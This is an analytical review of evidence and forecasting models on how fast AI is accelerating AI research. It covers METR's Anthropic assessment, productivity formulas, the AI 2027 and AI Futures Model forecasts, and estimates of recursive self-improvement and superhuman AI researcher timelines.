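The result depends heavily on u. If only 10% of the work couldn't be automated, a tenfold speed-up of the rest would make the whole 5.3 times as fast, and even an unlimited speed-up of the rest couldn't make it more than 10 times as fast. The researchers whom Epoch AI interviewed seemed to spend relatively little time on hypotheses and planning, which suggests that u could be small. But u also includes waiting for experiments to finish, and better coding agents can't shorten a two-week training run much.

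### Running different experiments

This calculation assumes that the researcher does the same work as before, only faster. When code takes little effort to write, she will probably do different work. For example, the researcher who wanted to sort documents from easy to hard had to decide what counts as an easy document. With agents to write the code, she could test ten definitions instead of thinking hard about which one to try, and the extra experiments would replace some of her judgement.

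A standard formula from economics allows for this:

research output = (code)^0.5 × (other work)^0.5.

If she still spends half her time on code but gets ten times as much of it, her output rises by a factor of √10, or about 3.2, rather than 1.8. Her output has no fixed ceiling, but each further doubling of code raises it by only 41%.

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, applied formulas of this kind to Anthropic's figures. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years. Under the formula above, that makes a researcher √8, or about 2.8, times as productive.

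Kwa also uses the eightfold increase in code as evidence against a strict bottleneck. Suppose every project needed a fixed amount of code and a fixed amount of other work, and coding used to take half the time. Even if coding then took no time, researchers could finish only twice as many projects and would write only twice as much code. If extra code were a very poor substitute for other work, coding would have to be at least 23 times as fast to explain the increase, which Kwa finds implausible.

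It is unclear how much of the extra code is useful. Anthropic thinks the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a METR trial in early 2025, developers wrote roughly 1.8 times as much code per task when they could use AI, though the uncertainty was large. If the same is true at Anthropic, code output adjusted for this effect rose about 4.4-fold, and researchers became 2.1 times as productive. If half of the remaining code is also barely useful, the productivity multiple falls to 1.5. Kwa estimates about 2.5, but others at METR disagree.

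Experiments also need chips. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* is the origin of a rough formula for this:

research progress = (labour)^0.55 × (research computing)^0.45.

With no extra computing, researchers who are 2.8 times as productive make progress only about 1.8 times as fast.

Substituting experiments for judgement also works only when an experiment can show which option is best, so it won't help a company decide which safety problem will matter most in five years.

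### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most direct evidence on whether research has sped up is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic for over eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use.

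METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which progress since October 2025 has been 1.9 times as fast as before (95% interval: 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate was 1.4.

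METR also guessed that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, but found that AI could not make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training by itself. If both are right, they support Paleka, because progress at Anthropic roughly doubled, mostly thanks to AI, while people were still doing the central parts of the research.

Outsiders can't check much of this. METR states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic's own view was close to METR's, at least in private. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company told the public in August that AI had not yet sped up its research by a factor of 2, while the central estimate in the private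 version of the same document was just below 2.

The public data can also be read in other ways. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the released models alone could show a single jump when Mythos arrived and no lasting change in speed, though this reading is hard to maintain once the unreleased models are added. But dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, found that a jump at Mythos followed by progress 1.63 times as fast as before also fits well.

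A more serious objection is that agents may not be the main cause of the acceleration. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist notes in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI's rate of progress on the public index also roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced models trained to reason with large-scale reinforcement learning. Coding agents were not good enough then to explain it. Anthropic's models show no such change until late 2025, so they may have got the same boost later. In that case, the acceleration would come mostly from training on verifiable rewards, not from agents helping with research. METR accepts that other factors probably contributed in late 2025 but thinks AI is the main cause now, for reasons that are redacted.

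### How much faster researchers would have to be

If AI has doubled the pace of AI progress, it must have made researchers more than twice as productive. Cotra (2026) estimates the required increase in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Models improve through better algorithms and more training compute, so doubling overall progress through algorithms alone requires algorithmic progress to become two to three times as fast. Algorithmic progress depends on both labour and experiments. If these matter equally and the compute for experiments grows no faster than before, labour has to become 2² to 3², or 4 to 9, times as productive. Cotra thinks the true figure may now be about 10, because ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Anthropic's staff informally report about 12.

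These numbers are hard to reconcile with the fourth premise. By the bottleneck calculation, researchers can be 4 times as fast overall only if AI speeds up at least 75% of their original work, and 9 times as fast only if it speeds up at least 89%. The part of research that AI can't help with would then probably be small, unless extra experiments are replacing a good deal of judgement.

Extra compute for experiments would make the numbers less extreme. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration, but Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that the compute used for experiments may have. A company whose researchers become K times as productive has a strong incentive to give them K times as much compute for experiments. In the formula above, progress then rises by a factor of K^0.55 × K^0.45 = K, and labour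 accounts for 55% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. That makes AI's direct share 55% of METR's 80%, or 44%.

On this account, researchers would need to be only two to three times as productive to explain Cotra's figures, and AI could have left as much as a third to a half of their original work untouched. But Tadepalli infers the extra computing from Anthropic's incentives, not from records of what it did. AI would also still matter on this account, since the company would have had less use for the extra chips if its researchers hadn't become faster.

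### Progress that is easy to measure

All of these estimates concern progress on tasks with clear answers. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds faster progress on three metrics, which mostly cover programming and mathematics, and warns that progress may not have sped up in the same way on tasks that are harder to check. A company's models could therefore be improving twice as fast as before on benchmarks but much less than twice as fast at research.

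*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's next publication, addresses how hard it has become to measure the rest. METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model can complete with a given probability. METR determines task lengths by timing people on the same tasks. This was manageable when the hardest tasks took hours, but timing a month-long task requires someone to spend a month on it. The latest version therefore includes tasks whose length METR has only estimated. It also includes more open-ended tasks, which people have to score.

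Models did poorly on these, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The fourth premise concerns this kind of judgement, but two tasks are a small sample, and the first result depends on what METR's staff find useful.

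Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and take the automation of AI research seriously, but they object that most tests of progress towards it use tasks with easily checked answers. They point out that expert reviewers rejected the papers that Kirgis and colleagues' agents wrote. The rejections are good evidence that a chasm exists, but showing that it is growing would take at least one more round of the same test.

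There is some evidence that the gap between benchmark results and real work is growing. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with figures from real work at OpenAI and Google. For tasks that agents complete 80% of the time, the extrapolated lengths are 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's for the same models. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predicted. However, an 80% threshold is very sensitive to bad tasks. If more than a fifth of the requests at every length were impossible, no model could reach 80%.

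Both sides expect benchmark scores to rise, so higher scores won't settle the disagreement. Repeating the test on unpublished research questions with each new generation of agents would help settle it, provided reviewers kept to the same standard. The marks should soon rise well above the 2 and 1 out of 6 that the first papers received if the acceleration METR measured is general, but they will fall further behind the benchmark scores if Kapoor and colleagues are right.

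Low marks would not settle whether research can speed up without agents that have good judgement. To answer that, METR or another outside group would have to track a company's overall progress, including on open-ended tasks, and the computing it uses for experiments. If the agents' papers stay bad but progress becomes three or four times as fast without a matching increase in computing, Paleka would be right that people and fast agents together are enough to speed up research. If progress instead levels off at about twice the old rate while coding agents keep improving, human judgement or slow experiments are probably limiting it.

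## How forecasting models treat the gap between automated coding and automated research

Forecasters who set separate dates for automated coding and automated research must estimate the gap between them. That gap should be long if research feedback is as slow and unreliable as the argument's second premise states, but several prominent forecasts put it at about a year or less. The forecasters mostly based these estimates on their own judgment of how fast research taste will improve, because nobody has measured how much poor feedback slows the learning of taste.

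### The AI 2027 takeoff forecast

AI 2027 is a scenario from April 2025 in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent by the end of 2027. Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) explained the numbers behind its final stages in *Takeoff Forecast*. They assumed that a "superhuman coder" would arrive in March 2027, meaning an AI system that matches the best human coder at the coding in AI research, works 30 times as fast, and is cheap enough for a company to run 30 copies per human researcher.

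The forecast estimated how long people would need to reach each later step without AI help or extra chips. It then simulated how much sooner each step would happen with AI speeding up the work.

| Step | Time for people alone (median) | Speed-up from AI during the step | Median date reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher | 15% chance of no time, otherwise 4 years | 5 times, rising to 25 | July 2027 |
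| To superintelligent AI researcher | 19 years | 25 times, rising to 250 | November 2027 |
| To superintelligence in every field | 95 years | 250 times, rising to 2,000 | April 2028 |

The first step covers the gap between automated coding and automated research. Four years of human work would take 0.8 years at 5 times the speed and about two months at 25 times. With the speed-up rising along the way, the median estimate was 0.3 years (about four months) and the 90th percentile was 0.95 years. An aggregate of four forecasts from the company FutureSearch gave a median of 0.55 years.

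The estimate of four years combines four cases.

| What a superhuman coder would still need | Probability | Time for people alone |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, or almost nothing | 15% | None |
| New training tasks that take no more computing than the coder's | 25% | 2 years |
| New training tasks that take much more computing | 30% | About 5 years |
| A scientific advance | 30% | About 5 years |

The forecast gives two examples of why a scientific advance might be necessary. One is poor feedback, since research might be so much harder to evaluate than code that it requires new training methods. The other is that scientists may have to learn from less data than engineers do. Kokotajlo and Lifland also recognized that a lack of correct answers could make it hard to build new training tasks. But they pointed out that there is also no answer key for secure, clean code that does what a scientist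 intended, so the methods that worked for the coder might work for the researcher with some adjustment. The improvement in merge quality on FrontierCode partly supports this.

Kokotajlo and Lifland acknowledge that the probabilities and durations are guesses. They thought an obstacle like this would take years, but not decades, to overcome. They based this on the pace of the past decade, when game-playing AI went from AlphaGo to the far more data-efficient EfficientZero.

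The assumed speed-up affects the result more than the feedback problem does. If the speed-up rises steadily from 5 to 25 times, the five years needed for a scientific advance shrink to about five months. Even 15 years, the top of the range for that case, would shrink to about 14 months. If superhuman coders only doubled the pace of research, the five years would shrink to two and a half.

*AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* criticizes the speed-ups assumed in the forecast. The median estimates of how long the three steps would take people alone add up to well over a century, and the speed-ups cut that to about a year. Kokotajlo and Lifland allowed for bottlenecks in the first step, where they guessed that making coding about 100 times faster would make research only 5 times faster, because people would still have to choose the experiments and wait for them to run. In the later steps AI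 can choose the experiments too, but the chips don't get any faster, so speed-ups of 250 or 2,000 times are much harder to defend.

The scenario's early predictions have held up moderately well. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that progress on the scenario's quantitative measures was about 65% of the predicted pace, which they later revised to about 75%. At 65%, the period from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. These grades don't test the four-month gap, which was still in the future.

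### The AI Futures Model

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced this forecast with the AI Futures Model, which has three stages. The first ends with the Automated Coder (AC), the second ends with the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), and the third covers how fast AI improves itself after that. The second stage is the gap between automated coding and automated research, and it lasts until AI research taste rises from its level at AC to that of the best human researcher.

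In the model, progress in software depends on research effort:

research effort = research taste × experiment throughput.

Taste is the value a project gets from each experiment, so doubling it is as good as doubling the number of experiments. Experiment throughput depends on the computing available for experiments and on coding labour:

throughput = (α × C^ρ + (1 − α) × L^ρ)^(1/ρ).

C is experiment compute raised to the power 0.65, and L is coding labour raised to the power 0.5, because a tenfold increase in either input raises output by less than tenfold. The weight α sets the relative importance of C and L. The median estimate of ρ is −0.155, and a negative value means that neither input can fully replace the other.

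Even unlimited coding labour would raise throughput only to a ceiling. The forecasters' 90% range for this ceiling is 2 to 201 times the normal rate, so they are extremely unsure how much automated coding alone could accelerate research. If the ceiling is 20 times the normal rate, near the middle of that range on a logarithmic scale, 100 times as much coding labour would raise throughput to only 2.1 times the normal rate. Research taste therefore becomes central once coding labour is abundant.

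The model measures an AI's research taste on the scale of human researchers. A researcher at the 99.9th percentile, 3.1 standard deviations above the median, has 3.7 times the taste of a median one. AI taste rises linearly on this scale as effective compute grows exponentially. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by software efficiency, so better algorithms raise it just as extra chips do.

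The forecasting model explicitly represents slow experiments, but mainly as a shortage of computing power. In August 2026 the forecasters also began to simulate training runs, because a better algorithm can't make AI more capable until someone trains a model with it. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reports that this change lowers the model's estimated chance of a very fast takeoff.

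The model has no separate term for unverifiable feedback. Taste depends on effective compute, not on how many experiments an agent has learned from or how many of its decisions could be scored. A forecaster who thinks poor feedback will hold taste back has to manually lower taste's starting level at AC or its rate of improvement. Some forecasters also adjust the result afterwards. In December, Lifland moved the median date for automated coding from late 2030 to mid-2032, partly because the model leaves out possible shortages of training data.

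The model also gives a condition for what the AI Futures Project calls a taste-only singularity, in which better taste alone makes each doubling of AI capability come faster than the one before. Suppose the computing for experiments and training stays fixed and coding gets no better. After software efficiency doubles, ideas are harder to find, and the next doubling needs 2^β times as much research effort. But AI taste has also grown by a factor of 2^m, where m is the number of times taste doubles for each doubling of effective compute. The next doubling therefore takes

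2^(β − m)

times as long as the last one. If β is 0.5 and m is 0.6, each doubling takes about 7% less time than the one before, and progress keeps accelerating until it nears some limit. If m is 0.4, each takes about 7% longer and progress slows down. In December, Lifland's parameters gave a 38% chance that m exceeds β.

### Replacing the guess about taste

Jaffe and Sherburn used TasteVal to replace one of these judgements with a measurement. They compared each model's compute multiplier with its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Since GPT-5.2, the multiplier has doubled with every 4.6 ECI points, compared with every 15.7 points before. Kokotajlo's parameters from August 2026 imply a doubling about every 8 points. Jaffe and Sherburn replaced the 8 with 4.6 and ran 10,000 simulations.

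| Result | About 8 ECI points per doubling | 4.6 ECI points per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a taste-only singularity | 51% | 88% |
| Median arrival of superintelligence | 2030.5 | 2028.9 |
| Chance of superintelligence before 2030 | 46% | 69% |

The model is very sensitive to this number, but the measurement is not precise enough to rule out the old guess of 8 points, because the 95% interval for the new rate runs from 3.1 to 8.8. Jaffe and Sherburn call the results naive extrapolations and do not offer them as forecasts. They assume that the trend since GPT-5.2 will continue, and that taste improves as fast in frontier research as on eight tasks that use one chip and have quick, reliable scores.

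Jaffe and Sherburn also assume that the parts of taste TasteVal doesn't measure, such as choosing problems, improve equally fast per ECI point. These parts have the worst feedback, so they should improve more slowly if the argument's second and third premises are right. They acknowledge that their results would be upper bounds in that case.

As a rough calculation, suppose overall taste is the geometric mean of a measured part that doubles every 4.6 points and an unmeasured part that doubles every 15.7 points, the old rate. Overall taste would then double every 7.1 points, close to Kokotajlo's original guess, and most of the change in the table would disappear.

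The same assumption also affects the gap. An AC with the taste of a median researcher would need 3.7 times as much taste to match the best, which is about 1.9 doublings. On TasteVal's recent trend of one doubling every three months, that takes just under six months. If ECI keeps rising at its recent pace, it takes about nine months at 7.1 ECI points per doubling and about ten months at 8 points. All three gaps are short by the standards of the original argument. The gap would last several years only if the unmeasured skills improved far more slowly or if no amount of experimental skill could replace them.

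### A threshold for self-sustaining progress

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, built a model without any milestones. They ask when AI progress could keep accelerating with no growth in outside inputs such as researchers and training compute. The condition is that the product of three numbers exceeds 1:

return to research × research effort gained per ECI point × ECI points gained from better algorithms.

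The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research inputs. Both have roughly tripled each year, so Cunningham and colleagues set it to 1. The last number is about 6.5, because ECI has risen by about 6.5 points each time training compute grew by a factor of e, or about 2.7, and they assume that better algorithms work as well as more compute. The condition is then

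1 × (effort gained per ECI point) × 6.5 > 1,

so each ECI point has to add more than 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.154, to research effort on a logarithmic scale. In plain terms, a model one point better must make research about 15% more productive.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual gain has been about 9% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when there was no conclusive evidence that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's engineers later reported that Claude made them four times as productive, which works out to about 9% per point, compounded over the 16 points. Meeting the threshold would have required a nearly twelvefold gain. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is probably too high, but they also expect the gain per point to be rising.

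The conclusion depends heavily on the return to research. Cunningham and colleagues use an estimate that algorithmic efficiency triples each year, but they also cite a newer estimate that it grows tenfold. If research inputs still triple, the tenfold estimate implies a return of about 2.1, which lowers the threshold to about 0.07, and 9% per point is already enough. But OpenAI has reported that the share of its research compute spent on running coding models grew 100-fold in six months. If this means total research inputs are growing much faster than threefold a year, the return is lower and the threshold is higher.

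The gap between coding and research appears in this model as a weaker effect of AI on research effort. If agents lack taste and can help with only some of the work, each extra ECI point eventually adds less. Cunningham and colleagues also connect this explicitly to checking. They expect AI to help most with algorithms that are cheap to verify, such as those for running a trained model efficiently, and less with new model designs. They divide algorithms into two parts:

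1 ÷ A = 1 ÷ A₁ + 1 ÷ A₂,

where A is overall efficiency and AI improves only A₂. If both parts start out using the same amount of computing, even an unlimited improvement in A₂ can only double A. Progress would then come in a spurt and stall until AI could also improve A₁. A similar division separates the narrow capabilities that help improve algorithms from the broad ones that matter to the rest of the economy, so AI could speed up on checkable tasks while improving slowly at others. These parts of the model show how poor feedback could matter, but Cunningham and colleagues attach no numbers to them and leave research taste to future work.

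The difficulty of learning about large models from small ones has a counterpart too. In an appendix, Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which

capability = min(A, T) × T,

where T is training compute. If T is 4, raising A from 4 to 100 changes nothing, because the better algorithms work only at a scale that the developer can't yet afford. Automated researchers would then have to wait for more chips, however good their taste was.

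Jaffe and Sherburn added taste to this model by treating it as extra computing for experiments. One doubling per 4.6 ECI points adds ln 2 ÷ 4.6, or 0.151, per point. The total gain in research effort per point is then

(share spent on experiments × 0.151) + (share spent on AI researchers × γ),

where γ is how much more work each AI researcher does per ECI point. Cunningham and colleagues put γ between 0.15 and 0.3. If a company divides its spending equally and γ is 0.2, the total is 0.176, which is above the threshold. More generally, a γ above about 0.21 is enough for almost any division of spending.

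This result holds only if AI directs every experiment and no money goes to human researchers. Cunningham and colleagues cite one estimate in which a third of the cost of training frontier models goes to people. If people still receive that share of spending, progress sustains itself only in the upper half of the range for γ. If experiments also take more than about 30% of spending, progress doesn't sustain itself anywhere in the range. So the calculation is useful mainly for predicting what might happen after the gap has closed, and helps very little in estimating how long closing it will take.

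### Later coding dates and longer gaps

Most of the AI Futures Project's forecast revisions during 2026 were to its date for automated coding. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, because METR's time horizon was growing faster than they had expected and Kokotajlo now thought that automated coding would require a horizon of one year instead of three.

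By August they had added two other ways to date AC, one from AI companies' revenue and one from how much AI speeds up coding. The simplest version of the second starts from Kokotajlo's guess that AI makes coders twice as fast, which is an excess of 1 over normal speed. That excess doubles every five months, and AC arrives when it reaches 19, meaning coding is 20 times as fast. This takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives May 2028. After weighing all the evidence, Kokotajlo gave a median date for AC of November 2027, Halstead gave January 2029 and Lifland gave January 2030.

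A forecast can put AC later without lengthening the gap after it. In August Kokotajlo gave even odds of SAR before 2029, about a year after the median for AC. Lifland's settings gave much slower progress after AC. In the December version of the model, only 43% of simulations with them reached superintelligence within three years of AC. In many of the slower ones, a shortage of computing for experiments held research back, and research taste didn't improve fast enough to make up for it. Lifland's own estimate was 60%, partly because a company with abundant AI labour could switch to research that needs fewer experiments. Switching would also get around slow feedback, if enough such research exists.

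None of these gaps is based on a measurement of verifiability, but an estimate by Redwood Research could provide one. Redwood estimated that AI agents can complete easy-to-check software tasks about 20 times as long as the ordinary METR tasks they can complete, and considered a factor well above 100 plausible. It had expected a factor of about 4.

If the time horizon on both kinds of task doubles every four months, as Kokotajlo estimated in April, a factor of 20 is 4.3 doublings, so ordinary tasks are about 17 months behind. A factor of 100 would put them 27 months behind. METR's tasks are easier to check than open-ended research, so research could be even further behind. But this calculation assumes the gap never narrows. If automated coding sped up all AI progress, the same number of doublings would take less time.

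*Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else* argues that research outcomes are sparse and arrive late, which would justify a much lower rate of taste improvement than the AI Futures Project uses. The recent trend on TasteVal is evidence against such a low rate for experimental taste, but not for skill at choosing problems.

### The November 2026 update

In November the AI Futures Project moved its forecasts for automated research sharply earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

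Their main reason was METR's assessment of Anthropic. If AI caused 80% of a doubling in the pace of progress, it sped progress up by a factor of 2^0.8, or about 1.7. In August, even Kokotajlo, whose distribution was the most aggressive of the three, had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up that large by November. Lifland and colleagues then estimated when SAR would arrive in six ways.

| Method | Date of SAR |
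|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth of AI research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend workers' own reports of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in how much each ECI point speeds up research | July or December 2027 |
| Use Tom Davidson's simple model of AI improving its own software | Some time in 2027 |
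| Keep only the AI Futures Model simulations with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The first method's date depends on whether the calculation includes uncertainty about the parameters. The fourth method gives December if workers' reports are accurate and July if AI automated almost nothing a year earlier. The first three methods leave out any further speed-up from automation, so their dates could be too late. The workers may overestimate how much AI helps them, which would make the mid-2028 date too early.

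The agreement between the methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because several draw on the same company's data or on METR's estimate. At the low end of METR's range, progress is only 1.3 times as fast as before, and AI's share would be a speed-up of only 1.2 times. If large-scale reinforcement learning caused most of the acceleration, as nostalgebraist suggested, the forecasters have attributed too much of it to AI doing research.

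The February 2027 date is the least convincing. Lifland and colleagues got it by keeping only the simulations in which AI already speeds up progress 1.7 times, which were fewer than 4% of runs even under the most aggressive settings. In the median case among these, AI had the research taste of a median human researcher by September 2026, so it needed little time to reach the top. But the speed-up might instead have come from excellent engineering under human direction, as Paleka's account of acceleration suggests. In that case, the original settings were inaccurate for coding ability, and selecting the simulations with the best research taste would make the gap look too short. Epoch AI's November tests, in which the best models still missed the most important findings, fit this explanation better.

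Adding a second condition, that the speed-up was 1.2 times in May 2026, gives later dates because it rules out many of the simulations in which the speed-up was growing fastest. Lifland and colleagues call their attempts to explain the model's failure highly preliminary. They could not establish which parameters or assumptions were wrong, so it is unclear whether the part of the model that represents the gap between automated coding and automated research needs to change.

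Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees that forecasts should move earlier but worries that some people are overreacting. Mowshowitz puts the chance of SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50%, but would be surprised, though not shocked, if there were no deliberate slowdown and nobody had built something close to a SAR by the end of 2028. Mowshowitz also points out that when progress is exponential, a small change in how fast it accelerates can move the dates a lot.
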